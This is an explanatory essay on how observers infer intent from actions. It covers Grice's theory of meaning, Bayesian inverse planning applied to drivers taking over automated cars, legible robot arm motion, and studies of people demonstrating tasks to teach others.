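# How actions communicate intent, and what human takeovers tell automated cars

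## How an action can tell an observer what someone wants

People work out what others want largely by watching what they do, and roboticists have built machines that attempt the same. An observer sees only the action and has to infer the intent behind it, meaning the goal or preference that led the actor to choose it. Philosophers of language, psychologists and engineers have all studied this inference, including the more complicated case where an actor knows that someone is watching and can choose actions so that the observer will understand them.

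Suppose an automated car is steering itself along a motorway when the driver grabs the wheel and changes lane. Engineers call this a takeover, meaning that the human ends the automated driving and drives. The driver could have let the car carry on without any effort, so the car's software can safely infer that she preferred to steer at that moment. It cannot safely infer that the car was about to do something wrong. She may have seen a lost tyre in the lane that the cameras had missed, but she may instead have wanted an exit that was not on the planned route, or felt uneasy beside a lorry that the car was passing correctly. Any of these reasons could lead a sensible driver to take over, and she would move the wheel in much the same way in each case, so the takeover alone does not reveal which one she had.

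### Leaked and intended information

The driver was probably not trying to tell the car anything. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020), a paper on how robots can learn human preferences, separates information people communicate on purpose from information they "leak" while doing something else. One of its examples is a neat row of shoes by the front door. Somebody took the trouble to line them up, so a household robot can infer that somebody likes them that way, although nobody arranged them for the robot.

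*Meaning* (Grice, 1957), a paper in the philosophy of language, drew an older version of this distinction by separating two senses of the verb "to mean". In the natural sense, spots on the skin mean measles, and nobody can consistently say that the spots meant measles but that the patient did not have it. In the non-natural sense, three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full, and a passenger can accept that this is what the rings mean but add that the conductor has made a mistake. The rings also differ from the spots in that a person, the conductor, meant something by them.

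On Grice's account, a person means something by an action, in the non-natural sense, when he intends it to produce an effect in an audience by means of the audience's recognition of that intention. Grice reached this definition by rejecting simpler ones. Intending to cause a belief is not enough. A man who leaves someone else's handkerchief near the scene of a murder intends the detective to form a belief, but the handkerchief does not mean that its owner is guilty, and the plan works only if the detective does not notice the intention. Making the intention open is not enough either. When Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, he wants her to believe that John is dead and to see that he wants this, but the head would convince her even if she gave no thought to Herod. Grice then compares a photograph with a drawing. A man who shows Mr X a photograph of Mrs X in a compromising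 situation does not need Mr X to recognize his intention, because the photograph would have had the same effect if Mr X had found it by accident. If the man draws the scene instead, Mr X will learn something only if he takes the drawing as an attempt to inform him and not as a doodle.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* gives the example of an oncoming driver who flashes her headlights at you while you are stopped at an intersection at night. She intends you to believe that your own lights are off, to recognise that she intends this, and to treat that recognition as part of your reason for believing it. You check your lights because you ask yourself why she flashed hers, since the flash itself doesn't show whether yours are on.

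Grice gives a traffic example in which a policeman stops a car either by waving or by standing in its way. Waving works only if the driver understands what the policeman wants, while standing in the road works on any driver who wants to avoid hitting him. Grabbing the wheel is more like standing in the road, because the car turns whether or not its software can infer why. But a takeover does not fit neatly into Grice's natural sense of meaning, because it can happen when nothing was wrong with the car's driving. The most similar case in Grice's paper is a man putting on a tail coat. People who see him conclude that he is going to a dance, and they are usually right, but he has not told them so.

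Roboticists make a similar distinction between explicit and implicit communication, but they disagree about how to define it. *Effects of Nonverbal Communication on Efficiency and Robustness in Human-Robot Teamwork* (Breazeal, Kidd and colleagues, 2005) classifies communication by whether the sender intends to share the information. A robot that nods in answer to a question communicates explicitly, whereas a robot whose gaze happens to reveal what it is attending to communicates implicitly. *Efficient and Trustworthy Social Navigation Via Explicit and Implicit Robot-Human Communication* (Che, Okamura and Sadigh, 2018) reserves "explicit" for deliberate, unambiguous signals whose meanings the parties have established beforehand, and uses "implicit" for whatever a person has to infer from context and common ground.

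The two definitions conflict when a robot slows down in a corridor to show a pedestrian that it will give way. Breazeal's group would have to call the slowing explicit because it is deliberate, while for Che's group it is implicit because the pedestrian still has to work out what it is for. Campos and Adorno (2024), in *A study on the effects of mixed explicit and implicit communications*, compare such definitions and point out that facial expressions are hard to classify by intention, since people adjust them when they know that others are looking. They instead classify signals by how directly the receiver can interpret them. *Communicative Robot Signals* (2023) keeps the category of implicit signals but suggests dividing it into intended and unintended ones, and notes that an observer may read unintended meanings into a motion that its designer thought purely functional. The terms matter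 less than the two issues they combine, which are whether the actor wanted the observer to learn something and whether a prior agreement fixed what the signal stands for.

Leaked information can be useful in practice. Breazeal and colleagues had 21 people teach a humanoid robot called Leonardo the names of three buttons and then get it to switch them all on. In one condition, Leonardo's gaze followed the person's pointing finger, and the robot showed confusion when it could not parse a sentence. In the other, it looked straight ahead except just before pressing or pointing at a button, and revealed its state only in reply to questions. The task took 101 seconds on average with the extra cues and 175 without, mainly, it seems, because people noticed at once when the robot had not looked at the right button. These figures are rough, because each condition had only nine usable recordings. Campos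 and Adorno later found no significant change in task time when they added implicit cues to a virtual agent or a humanoid robot, although their participants did find the agents more transparent. Calling Leonardo's gaze undeliberate is also a little odd, because although the robot had no plan to inform anybody, its designers gave it a moving gaze so that people would read it.

Information can pass even between agents that do not represent one another's goals or intend to communicate. In *Multi-Agent Curricula and Emergent Implicit Signaling*, Grupen, Lee and Selman (2022) trained simulated pursuers to catch a faster evader. The pursuers observed only positions and had no channel for messages. Those trained with the paper's method exchanged up to 0.375 bits of information per time-step on average, compared with at most 0.15 for the other methods tested, as measured by how much one pursuer's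 position influenced another's behaviour.

### Inverse planning

A planner starts from a goal and looks for a sensible action. An observer can do the reverse, starting from the action and asking which goal would make it sensible. This is called inverse planning, a term that the cognitive scientists Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum used in the title of a 2009 paper.

The observer starts with the choice set, the options the actor could have taken. For the driver, these include at least taking the wheel and leaving it alone. The observer then needs the value of each option to the actor under each intent the actor might have. Jeon and colleagues express an intent as a reward function r, which assigns a number to every course of events the robot might bring about. They link options to courses of events through what they call a grounding function. Leaving the wheel alone corresponds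 to the path the car had planned, and taking it corresponds to the path the driver steers. Jeon and colleagues treat switching a robot off in the same way, as a choice against letting it continue. The observer can then compare very different options, because each now stands for something the machine will end up doing.

People do not always pick the option that is best for them, so the observer also needs a model of how values turn into choices. The usual one is Boltzmann-rational choice, in which the probability of an option rises exponentially with its value:

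P(c | r) = exp(β × r(c)) / Σ exp(β × r(c′))

Here c is the option chosen, r(c) is short for the value of what that option leads to, and the sum in the denominator runs over every option c′ in the choice set. The parameter β (beta) sets how strongly value governs choice. Bayes' rule then reverses the direction of the inference:

P(r | c) = P(c | r) × P(r) / Σ P(c | r′) × P(r′)

P(r) is the observer's belief in an intent before the action, and this time the sum runs over all the intents under consideration.

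An example with invented numbers shows how the formulas work. Suppose that drivers either all object to the path an automated car takes round a certain bend or are all content with it, and that the engineers initially give objection a probability of 5%. For a driver who objects, taking the wheel is worth 2 units more than not taking it. For a contented driver, who finds steering a chore, it is worth 2 units less. With β at 1, the objecting driver takes over with a probability of 0.88 and the contented one with a probability of 0.12. After one takeover, the probability that drivers object to the path rises from 5% to 28%. Contentment is still more likely, because the engineers thought objection unlikely and contented drivers sometimes take the wheel too. If a second driver takes over at the same bend, and the two drivers' choices are related only through whether drivers object to the path,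 the probability of objection rises to 74%.

How much the observer learns from a takeover depends heavily on β. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, so a takeover is equally likely under either hypothesis and the 5% probability doesn't change. At β = 2 a single takeover raises it to 74%. As β grows without limit, the person always picks the best option, and the observer can treat the choice as a hard constraint that rules out any preferences under which another option would have been better. Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential form by modeling a person who "satisfices", Herbert Simon's term for settling for an option that is good enough. This person's expected reward falls short of the best available by some amount ε. Of all the probability distributions with that shortfall, the Boltzmann distribution has the greatest entropy, so it adds no further assumption about how the person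 chooses. Each value of ε corresponds to one value of β, with a smaller shortfall giving a higher β. The derivation justifies the family of curves, but the observer still has to determine how careful a particular driver is, and one who sets β too high will infer firm preferences from a twitch of the hand.

Mistakes about the choice set, meaning the options a person chose from, are harder to notice. What an action reveals depends on which options the person rejected. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a small simulated world in which a robot has to reach a goal square with a rug in the way. If a person compares two paths that both end at the goal and prefers the one that goes round the rug, the robot learns to avoid the rug but learns nothing about the goal. If she instead demonstrates her own path round the rug to the goal, she implicitly rejects every other path, including those that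 never reach the goal, so the robot can infer that she cares about the goal as well.

Jeon and colleagues warn that the robot does not observe an implicit choice set and may get it wrong. Suppose an automated car has a button that makes it drive more slowly, and a driver is equally likely to have either of two complaints: the car is going too fast, or it is steering badly. If the complaint is speed, pressing the button is worth 2 units, taking the wheel 1 and doing nothing 0. If the complaint is steering, taking the wheel is worth 2 and the other options are worth 0. With β at 2, an observer who sees a takeover gives bad steering a probability of 89%, because a driver who minded the speed would probably have pressed the button. But if drivers do not know about the button, they are choosing only between taking the wheel and doing nothing. The correct probability is then 53%, so the takeover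 is almost no evidence of which complaint they had. More data would not correct the observer's mistake. After three independent takeovers, the observer would give bad steering a probability of 99.8%, even if all three drivers only wanted to slow down.

Jeon and colleagues propose that robots should learn from how a person chooses to intervene, which they call "meta-choice". Someone who turns a robot off has also decided against correcting it or speaking to it. This inference is sound as long as the person knew of the alternatives and had time to use them. A driver with half a second to react may have fewer options than the dashboard's designers assume.

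### Pragmatic inference

Everything so far assumes a literal actor, who pursues a goal without considering what an observer will infer. But an actor who knows that an observer is making this inference can choose actions that steer it. Roboticists call a movement legible when an observer can tell its goal early and with confidence. Yang and Mavrogiannis (2025), in *Implicit Communication in Human-Robot Collaborative Transport*, built a robot that steers its partner's inference while the two carry an object past an obstacle without speaking. The robot uses Bayes' rule to calculate, from how both partners move the object, the probability that they will pass the obstacle on the left or the right (with several obstacles, the probability of each combination of sides). It treats these probabilities as an estimate of what its partner believes. When choosing its next movement, it weighs progress towards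 the destination and obstacle avoidance against the remaining uncertainty, so it sometimes pushes the object in a direction that makes the plan clearer. In a study with 24 participants, teams performed better with this controller than with alternatives that had no communicative mechanism, and people judged the robot more fluent and competent.

A pedagogic actor chooses actions partly so that an observer will infer the right goal. The observer then has more evidence, because the actions the actor didn't choose also count. Drawing conclusions in this way is called pragmatic inference, and the idea comes from the study of conversation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Grice held that listeners assume a speaker's contribution suits the purpose of the talk. If a driver complains that she is low on petrol and a passer-by mentions a station round the corner, she will infer that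 he thinks it is open, since the remark would otherwise be useless to her. He did not say that it was open, and he can take the suggestion back by adding that he does not know whether it is.

The rational speech acts model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, turned this reasoning into a calculation. It starts with a listener who takes words literally, adds a speaker who chooses words with that listener in mind, and ends with a second listener who reasons about that speaker. The same recursion works for actions. For example, there may be two paths, A and M, and two goals that the observer thinks equally likely. Path A suits only goal 1, while path M suits both.

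A literal actor with goal 1 has no reason to prefer either path and takes each with probability 1/2. With goal 2 he always takes M. An observer who assumes a literal actor and sees him take A knows that the goal is 1. If the observer sees M, Bayes' rule gives

P(goal 2 | M) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 2/3.

Now let the actor be pedagogic and suppose that he knows how this observer reasons. If he has goal 1, he wants the observer to believe in goal 1, and he picks paths in proportion to the belief that each would produce. Path A would produce a belief of 1 and path M a belief of 1/3, so he takes A with probability 1 / (1 + 1/3) = 3/4 and M with probability 1/4. With goal 2 he still has only M. An observer who knows all this and sees M calculates

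P(goal 2 | M) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/4) = 4/5.

The observer has seen the actor take the same path, and the possible goals are the same, but the probability has risen from 2/3 to 4/5 because the actor did not take path A. If he had goal 1, he would probably have taken path A to make that clear.

The pedagogic actor is a Boltzmann-rational actor with β equal to 1 that values a path by the logarithm of the observer's belief, so it picks paths in proportion to that belief. The value can also include the actor's own time and effort. If path A is a detour, and the extra distance halves its weight in every choice, the two probabilities fall from 2/3 and 4/5 to 3/5 and 9/13 (about 0.69). They fall because an option the actor turned down tells the observer less if there was an ordinary reason to turn it down.

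The reasoning can continue past the first round. On seeing path M, an observer would give goal 2 a probability of 6/7 after the second round and 8/9 after the third, and further rounds would bring it closer to certainty. In the limit, M would mean goal 2, even though the two parties had agreed on nothing and M would serve either goal. Hardly anyone consciously goes through even the first round. Grice's account of meaning faces the same objection because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, speakers and audiences rarely, if ever, reason in the way he suggests. The model is safer as an account of what an observer can infer from an action, given assumptions about the actor, than as a description of anyone's thoughts.

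Those assumptions can be wrong in either direction. An observer who mistakes a literal actor for a pedagogic one will be 80% sure of goal 2 after seeing M, but right only two times in three. The opposite mistake makes the observer too cautious, because he underuses evidence that the actor gave deliberately. Software would be overconfident if it counted every mile without a takeover as the driver's approval of everything the car did, since the driver may have noticed a fault and decided it wasn't worth steering to correct.

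A convention, meaning a shared rule that gives an action a meaning it would not have from its effects alone, can spare an observer much of the reasoning about what an actor wants. Three rings of a bell can mean that a bus is full, but a passenger who did not know the rule could not work this out from the effects of the ringing. Che and colleagues relied on a rule of this kind when they fitted people with a wearable device through which a robot could signal its plan by touch. But an actor can mean something without a convention. Grice preferred his distinction between natural and non-natural meaning to the common one between "natural" and "conventional" signs, partly because certain gestures have non-natural meaning but are not conventional in any ordinary sense. For example, a host who gives a lingering guest a little push towards the door relies on the guest to see what he wants without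 a shared code.

What an observer can conclude from an action therefore depends on whether the actor meant it to be read, what alternatives the actor had and knew about, and whether the actor and observer shared a convention. A driver who grabs the wheel normally means only to steer. She could have left the car alone, and no convention links her grip to a particular reason for taking over. But suppose she knows the manufacturer trains its cars on takeovers, and she lets smaller faults go but takes the wheel at this bend because she wants the cars to learn about the fault there. She is then a pedagogic actor, and software that had this information could draw a stronger conclusion from the same turn of the wheel.

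## A robot arm that shows early which object it will take

Two bottles stand side by side on a table. A robot arm reaches for the one on the right while a person waits to take the one it leaves. If the hand moves straight towards the bottle, she cannot tell at first which one it will take, because a straight reach for the left bottle would start in almost the same direction. She can tell sooner if the hand swings out to the right, although it then travels further.

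Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, separately defined two properties that roboticists had often assumed went together. Predictable motion is what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. Legible motion lets an observer who does not know the goal infer it quickly and confidently from the first part of the movement. The straight reach is more predictable, and the swing is more legible. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compare the difference to handwriting. People try to write legibly when someone else has to read it, but a friend who opened their diary would expect their everyday scrawl.

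### The formulas for predictable and legible motion

Both definitions assume that the observer expects the arm to move efficiently. A cost C represents what she regards as efficient, and Dragan and Srinivasa mostly use half the squared speed, added up over the whole movement:

C[ξ] = ½ ∫ |ξ′(t)|² dt

Here ξ is the path, which gives the hand's position at each time t, and ξ′ is its velocity. If the duration is fixed, the cheapest path is a straight line at constant speed. The predictability of any other path falls exponentially as its cost rises:

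Predictability[ξ] = exp(−C[ξ])

This is the Boltzmann-rational model of choice again, with low cost in place of high value.

Legibility depends on inverse planning. Suppose the observer has watched the hand move from its start S to a point Q. For each goal G, she asks what share of the probable paths from S to G begin with the movement she has seen. Adding up every possible path is impractical, so Dragan and Srinivasa approximate each sum by its cheapest path, which gives

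P(G | S→Q) = (1/Z) × P(G) × exp(−C[S→Q] − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))

V_G(Q) is the lowest cost of getting from Q to G, V_G(S) is the lowest cost from the start, P(G) is the observer's belief before the arm moved, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A goal becomes less probable if the movement so far would have been a wasteful way of getting there. The legibility score is the average probability that the observer gives to the true goal G* during the movement:

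Legibility[ξ] = ∫ P(G* | S→ξ(t)) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) makes the early part count for more. One choice is f(t) = T − t, where T is the duration.

An example with invented numbers shows why the legible path bends. The two objects are 2 units apart, the hand starts 3 units in front of the midpoint between them, and the reach takes 1 unit of time. The cost of the movement so far is the same for both goals, so it cancels. Forward movement also cancels, because it brings the hand closer to both objects equally. The logarithm of the odds in favour of the right-hand object is therefore 2x / (1 − t), where x is the hand's distance to the right of the centre line and t is the time since the reach began.

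On a straight reach, x = t, and the observer gives the right-hand object a probability of 66% after a quarter of the time and 88% after half. If the hand moves forward as before but swings outwards, so that x = t + 2t(1 − t), these probabilities rise to 84% and 98%. The legibility score rises from 0.73 to 0.83. The cost also rises, from 5 to 5.67, so an observer who knew the goal would think this path only about half as likely as the straight one.

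When the objects are closer together, a straight reach is harder to interpret, so the arm has to exaggerate its motion more. With three objects in a row, exaggeration cannot help the arm indicate the middle one, because a swing to either side would suggest a neighbour. Dragan and Srinivasa found that the most legible path to the middle object is the predictable one.

The robot's designers also have to give the formula a list of the goals the observer has in mind. If she thinks the arm might be reaching for a glass further to the right that isn't on the list, the swing meant to indicate the bottle will point her to the glass.

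The observer in the formula assumes the arm is a literal actor that moves efficiently, but it moves as a pedagogic actor would. If she knew it was moving pedagogically and saw the hand start straight ahead towards three objects in a row, she could infer that it was probably reaching for the middle one, because it would have swung out for either of the others.

### Whether people agree with the formulas

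Dragan and colleagues tested the two definitions on 432 people recruited online. They made videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB and a human arm, each reaching for one of two nearby objects along either a more predictable or a more legible path. They cropped the person's head out of the video so that viewers couldn't follow the person's gaze.

Some participants knew the goal, drew the path they expected and then rated how well the video matched it on a seven-point scale. The predictable paths scored an average of 0.8 points higher than the legible ones. Other participants did not know the goal and stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew it. Earlier correct answers scored higher, and wrong answers scored 0. The legible paths averaged 6.75 and the predictable ones 5.73, while guessing at random moments would have averaged 2.5. Both differences were statistically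 significant, but the type of path accounted for only about 2% of the variation in either measure.

HERB's supposedly predictable path matched people's expectations no better than its legible one. When Dragan and Srinivasa asked five more people how they thought HERB would reach for the bottle, they got five different answers. One person thought the hand was too big to go straight in without knocking over the other object, and another expected the robot to move one joint at a time. Dragan and Srinivasa concluded that their assumed cost function was not the one people had in mind. This is a serious problem for the method, because the legibility score uses the same cost function. If it is wrong, the robot may take a detour that looks normal to the observer and so doesn't help her see which object it will take. They suggest learning the cost function from movements that the observer demonstrates,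 or letting people get used to how the robot moves, though in early tests they found that familiarity helped much less when the motion was unnatural.

### How much exaggeration is too much

The definitions can score an existing path, and *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) describes how a robot can compute a legible one using functional gradient ascent. The program starts with the most predictable path, stored as a list of points, and calculates how moving each point slightly would change the legibility score. It then shifts the points in the direction that raises the score, spreads each shift along the path to keep it smooth, and repeats. The arm's outward swing results from this calculation. Dragan and Srinivasa did not program in exaggeration, which animators have long used to make movements clear.

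With two goals and this cost, the process never reaches a point where more exaggeration would lower the score. In the example above, the hand could follow x = t + 10t(1 − t), which takes it three times as far to the right as the object it wants. According to the formula, the observer should be 99.7% sure of the goal after a quarter of the time. A real person might well decide that the robot had broken down or was after something else, but the formula doesn't allow for either conclusion. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore set a maximum for the cost C, and the program improves legibility only within that limit. They call the permitted paths a "trust region" because they trust their model of the observer only for movements she would not find too strange. Once a path reaches the maximum, the program discards the part of each further step that would raise the cost.

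To find a good maximum, Dragan and Srinivasa showed 320 people a 28-second video of a dot heading for one of two goals, and kept 297 of the responses. Each person saw one of seven paths: the straight one, or one with a maximum cost of 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 or 320. As before, the score combined speed with accuracy. Every path with a maximum of 20 or more was significantly more legible than the straight one, and the average was highest at 40. They had expected legibility to fall again at the highest values, but it did not fall significantly. Individual scores showed that people who watched the most exaggerated path had either guessed near the beginning or waited until the end, which suggested that the middle of the movement had confused them.

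They checked this with 90 more people, who watched only the first half of a video, guessed the goal and rated their confidence. Confidence, which counted against anyone who guessed wrong, was higher for the path at 40 than for the straight path or the path at 320. The paper prints a p-value of 0.45 for its follow-up comparison, but this must be a misprint, since the test statistic beside it corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02. The clearer result is that people who saw the path at 320 were much more inclined to believe the dot was heading for neither goal.

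The evidence that too much exaggeration confuses people therefore comes mainly from the smaller study, which used one scene and a dot. The value of 40 applies only to that scene. For a new scene, Dragan and Srinivasa propose learning the maximum from the user or setting it according to how ambiguous the straight path would be. Obstacles make the problem harder because the most legible path may pass closer to an obstacle than people expect, and the program can no longer calculate the remaining cost to each goal with a simple formula.

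### Working beside the arm

The people in these studies watched videos and had no other task. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015) had 18 people prepare tea orders with a real robot. The robot fetched one of four coloured cups, and the participant had to work out which cup it was reaching for and collect the ingredients that matched its colour. Everyone worked with three kinds of motion: legible, predictable and "functional". The functional paths came from a standard planner, which tries random arm positions until it finds a way to the cup without a collision. The researchers used the third of the four orders as the test because the two remaining cups stood close together at the back.

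In that order, participants identified the cup 33% sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 were faster. Fifteen also finished the whole task sooner, but the average difference was not significant (p = 0.27). The video recordings showed that some participants identified the cup early and then hesitated, looking back at the robot to make sure. In the first order, where the cups stood well apart, legible motion made no difference.

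The experiment may also have favoured legible motion, because the researchers gave every reach the same duration. An arm must move faster to cover a longer path in the same time, and one already at its top speed would arrive later. Whether the longer path is worthwhile depends on how long the person would otherwise wait, and she would not wait at all in a task where everyone knows the order in advance. *But where are you going*, a paper on mobile robots that share spaces with people, notes that most studies of robot motion took place in laboratories or public spaces and that other factors may matter more in industry.

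Twelve of the 18 participants liked the legible motion best. They also tended to think it was the motion they would have expected. Some called it direct or efficient, and some wrongly said that the straight path had first gone towards the wrong cup. But the researchers also asked 16 other people online, who did not have to identify a cup, which motion better matched their expectations, and about 70% picked the straight one. The participants at the tea table seem to have mistaken the motion that helped them for the one they had expected.

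Participants also saw intentions in the functional motion, which was not designed to convey any. One person thought the robot was searching before it chose a cup, and another said it had "tricked" them. The planner had no model of an observer, so it could not have tried to trick anybody, though the researchers had picked its least legible paths for the test. Designers could, however, use the same mathematics to make a robot mislead people deliberately. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) extends the method to deception as well as to gestures. A person who infers the goal from a swing to the right is therefore trusting that the designers wanted people to know it.

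The observer's position also matters. *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization* (Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa, 2016) addresses the problem that a person sitting beside the robot can hardly see a swing to the right, although it is obvious from above or from across the table. The method projects the path and the objects onto the flat image that the observer sees, and calculates the path's penalties there. From the side, the more distant bottle appears higher in the image, so the arm exaggerates upwards. The new path incurs no greater penalty than the old one, but it is less legible to somebody who can see everything. Two people on different sides of the table may therefore need different movements.

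Nikolaidis and colleagues treat hidden stretches of the path in a similar way. While the hand is behind a box, the observer can only estimate its position from where it disappeared and how long ago. Exaggerating the motion there would not help her, so the arm moves almost straight behind the box and makes its detour where she can see it. In large user studies, people found paths that accounted for viewpoint and hidden areas significantly more legible than paths that ignored them.

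### Movement among other signals

A robot working with an active partner may need to exaggerate its motion less than an arm that someone is only watching. In the carrying task that Yang and Mavrogiannis studied, for example, the partner's pushes can make the plan clear.

*Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (Li, Chiossi and colleagues, 2025) treats movement as one of many ways a machine can communicate its intent. It sorts signals by what they convey (the machine's present state, its reasons or its future actions), by scope (an immediate action, a short sequence or a long-term goal), and by whether people see, hear or feel them. In this scheme, a legible reach is a visible signal about an immediate future action. It can show which cup the robot will take, but not why. Li and colleagues argue that people who know a task well can infer a machine's intent from slight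 cues, while those who are new to it need the machine's reasons or plans stated explicitly.

Their framework is a guide for designers, not a test of which signals work best, but it suggests an alternative to exaggeration. One of their examples is a cleaning robot that projects its planned path for people to see. An arm that did this could take the straight route to the bottle, and its designers would not have to guess what the observer considers efficient. But the observer would have to know that the line showed where the hand was about to go and not, for example, an area to keep clear of.

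## A teacher who demonstrates a task instead of just doing it

A robot arm exaggerates its reach only if it is programmed to consider an observer, but people adapt their actions to an observer without any such program. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of cooking a chicken. A cook who is alone just washes her hands after touching the raw meat. If she is teaching a beginner, she makes sure he sees her wash them thoroughly, so that he learns to keep raw meat away from other food, which he will also need to do when he cooks other dishes.

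### Doing and showing on a grid

Ho and colleagues compared doing a task with showing it to someone else in two online experiments. In one, 59 people moved through a grid with three possible goals. The researchers told everyone where the reward was. They paid one group for reaching it, and the other according to how well a partner did after seeing their path. To reach one of the goals, people could go right and then up, or up and then right. Going right first would also have made sense for a goal in the lower right corner, so going up first was more revealing. People who were showing took the more revealing route more often, even though the partner would also see where the path ended. They did so on an average of 1.82 trials out of three for each goal, compared with 1.05 for people who were just doing the task.

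The other experiment gave people more to teach. Its grid had a yellow goal tile worth 10 points, white tiles that were always safe, and orange, purple and blue tiles. Each of those three colours was either safe or lost the player 2 points a step, which made eight possible combinations. All 58 participants knew which colours were safe. Half only had to collect points. The researchers told the other half that a partner would watch their path without seeing the points and then play on a different grid, and that the partner's points would count towards the participant's own bonus. Because the grid would be different, the partner could not just copy the path and had to work out which colours were safe.

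People doing the task took efficient routes. Those showing it made detours through several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when they could have used white ones, and went back and forth across the boundary between two safe colours. On average, they made 1.38 return visits to tiles, compared with 0.10 for people doing the task. After reaching their first coloured tile, they made 87% of their visits to coloured tiles, compared with 82% for the other group. Both differences were statistically significant, but the two groups won about the same number of points. Extra moves over safe tiles took time but didn't lose points.

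### Planning over the observer's beliefs

A teacher who wants to explain "even numbers" by example will do better with 2, 18 and 202 than with 2, 2 and 2, because a pupil who saw only twos would probably conclude that the term meant the number 2. Ho and colleagues apply the same idea to paths:

P_showing(path | r) ∝ P_observing(r | path)^α

Here r is the true set of rewards, and P_observing is the probability that an observer who assumes a literal actor assigns to r after seeing the path. The parameter α sets how strongly the teacher favours the more convincing paths. At α = 1, this is the rule the pedagogic actor followed in the earlier two-path example.

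The formula scores whole paths, so a program has to list the possible ones first. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, instead treat a demonstration as a plan that unfolds move by move. An ordinary planner considers how each move would change the demonstrator's position. Their planner also keeps track of what a literal observer believes, and considers how each move would change that. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, use a simple version in which each move earns

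r′ = r + κ × (b_after − b_before)

In this formula, r is the ordinary reward for the move, b is the probability the literal observer assigns to the truth, and κ (kappa) is how much the demonstrator cares about teaching.

A two-by-two grid with invented numbers shows why such a planner repeats itself. The start is at the bottom left and the goal is at the top right. The tile above the start is white, which everyone knows is safe. The tile to the right of the start is orange, and the observer thinks it is equally likely to be safe or to deduct 2 points. Either route to the goal takes two moves, and each move deducts 1 point.

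Suppose the orange tile is safe. With β at 1, someone who is just doing the task takes each route with probability 1/2. If the tile were dangerous, the same person would step on it with probability 0.12. A literal observer who sees her step on it therefore raises the probability that it is safe from 50% to 81%. If he sees her take the white tile instead, he lowers that probability from 50% to 36%.

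Now suppose she wants to teach him, and κ is 20. Stepping on the orange tile earns her about 6 points for the change in his belief, while stepping on the white one would lose her about 3. She can then go back to the start and step on the orange tile again. Going back would be equally wasteful whether or not the tile was safe, so he learns nothing from it, but the second visit raises his belief to 95%. That earns her 2.8 points and the two extra moves lose her 2, so she does it. A third visit would raise his belief to 99%, which is worth only 0.8 points, so she goes on to the goal. She has used four moves when two would have been enough. In the real experiment, extra moves carried no penalty, and some participants took more than 25.

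The teacher has a harder time showing the observer that a tile is dangerous. If she avoids the orange tile because it is dangerous, his belief in the danger rises only from 50% to 64%, since someone who thought the tile was safe would have avoided it half the time anyway.

Ho and colleagues checked whether people showing the task had a plan or were just wandering. They fitted both kinds of planner to the paths of what appear to be the same 58 people. Adding an observer's beliefs to the planner did not significantly improve the fit for people doing the task (p = 0.15), but for people showing it, the improvement was far too large to be chance.

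A further experiment, with 80 people, tested whether demonstrators expect observers to infer what they are trying to do. Its grids had green "jumper" tiles that could carry a player over the next tile. The jumpers worked three times in four on rounds when they were strong and one time in four when they were weak. Demonstrators knew whether the jumpers were strong or weak, and had to show this to a partner whose answer would win or lose them 50 points. Players lost 10 points for landing on a red tile, so they lost an average of 2.5 points when trying to jump over one with strong jumpers and 7.5 with weak ones.

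An observer who asks why a teacher risked jumping over a red tile can infer that she expected the jump to work, even if it fails. If he could only count how often the jumps worked, he would learn just as much from a jump over a harmless tile. People who were demonstrating the task jumped more often than people who were only doing it, and a larger share of their jumps were risky. They seem to have relied on the observer to reason about their intentions. The groups were less clearly separated this time, because the planner with an observer's beliefs also fitted the people who were only doing the task somewhat better than the ordinary planner did.

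### What observers learned

Ho and colleagues then showed the paths from the coloured-tile experiment to new people and asked which colours were safe. Seeing a path from someone who had been showing the task rather than just doing it multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.5. Telling observers that the demonstrator was trying to communicate multiplied the odds by only 1.14. With the jumper tiles, 320 observers had to decide whether the jumpers were strong or weak. Paths from people who had been showing the task more than doubled the odds of a correct answer, while telling observers about the demonstrator's purpose made no difference. In these experiments, observers benefited mostly from what the teacher did and little from knowing that she was teaching.

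This knowledge seems to matter more in studies of young children, which Ho and colleagues used as further tests of their model. In an experiment by Király and colleagues (2013), infants watched an adult turn on a light by touching it with her head while her hands were either free or holding a blanket around her. If she had first called the infant's name and looked at the infant, the infants imitated the head action more often when her hands had been free. If she had not, whether her hands were free made no detectable difference. An adult with busy hands has to use her head, so her doing so is little evidence that the head is the right tool. An adult with free hands could more easily have used them, so if she is also trying to teach, she is probably showing the infant to use the head.

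In a study by Butler and Markman (2012), four-year-olds saw an experimenter put a magnetic block on some paperclips while tidying up. The children tried hardest to pick up paperclips with similar blocks when the experimenter had said "Look, watch this". A silent but deliberate placement had no more effect than an apparent accident, which suggests that the children were responding to the experimenter's wish to show them something, not just to a deliberate action. Ho and colleagues' model reproduces both patterns, but they built it after the results were known, so this is weaker evidence than a successful prediction.

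### When the person and the robot each reason about the other

The demonstrators so far were told to teach. In ordinary work, a person may teach only because a partner who understands her is more useful. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this as a game in which a human and a robot earn the same reward but only the human knows what it depends on. The paper proves that acting as she would if she were alone, even if she does it perfectly, is not always the human's best strategy.

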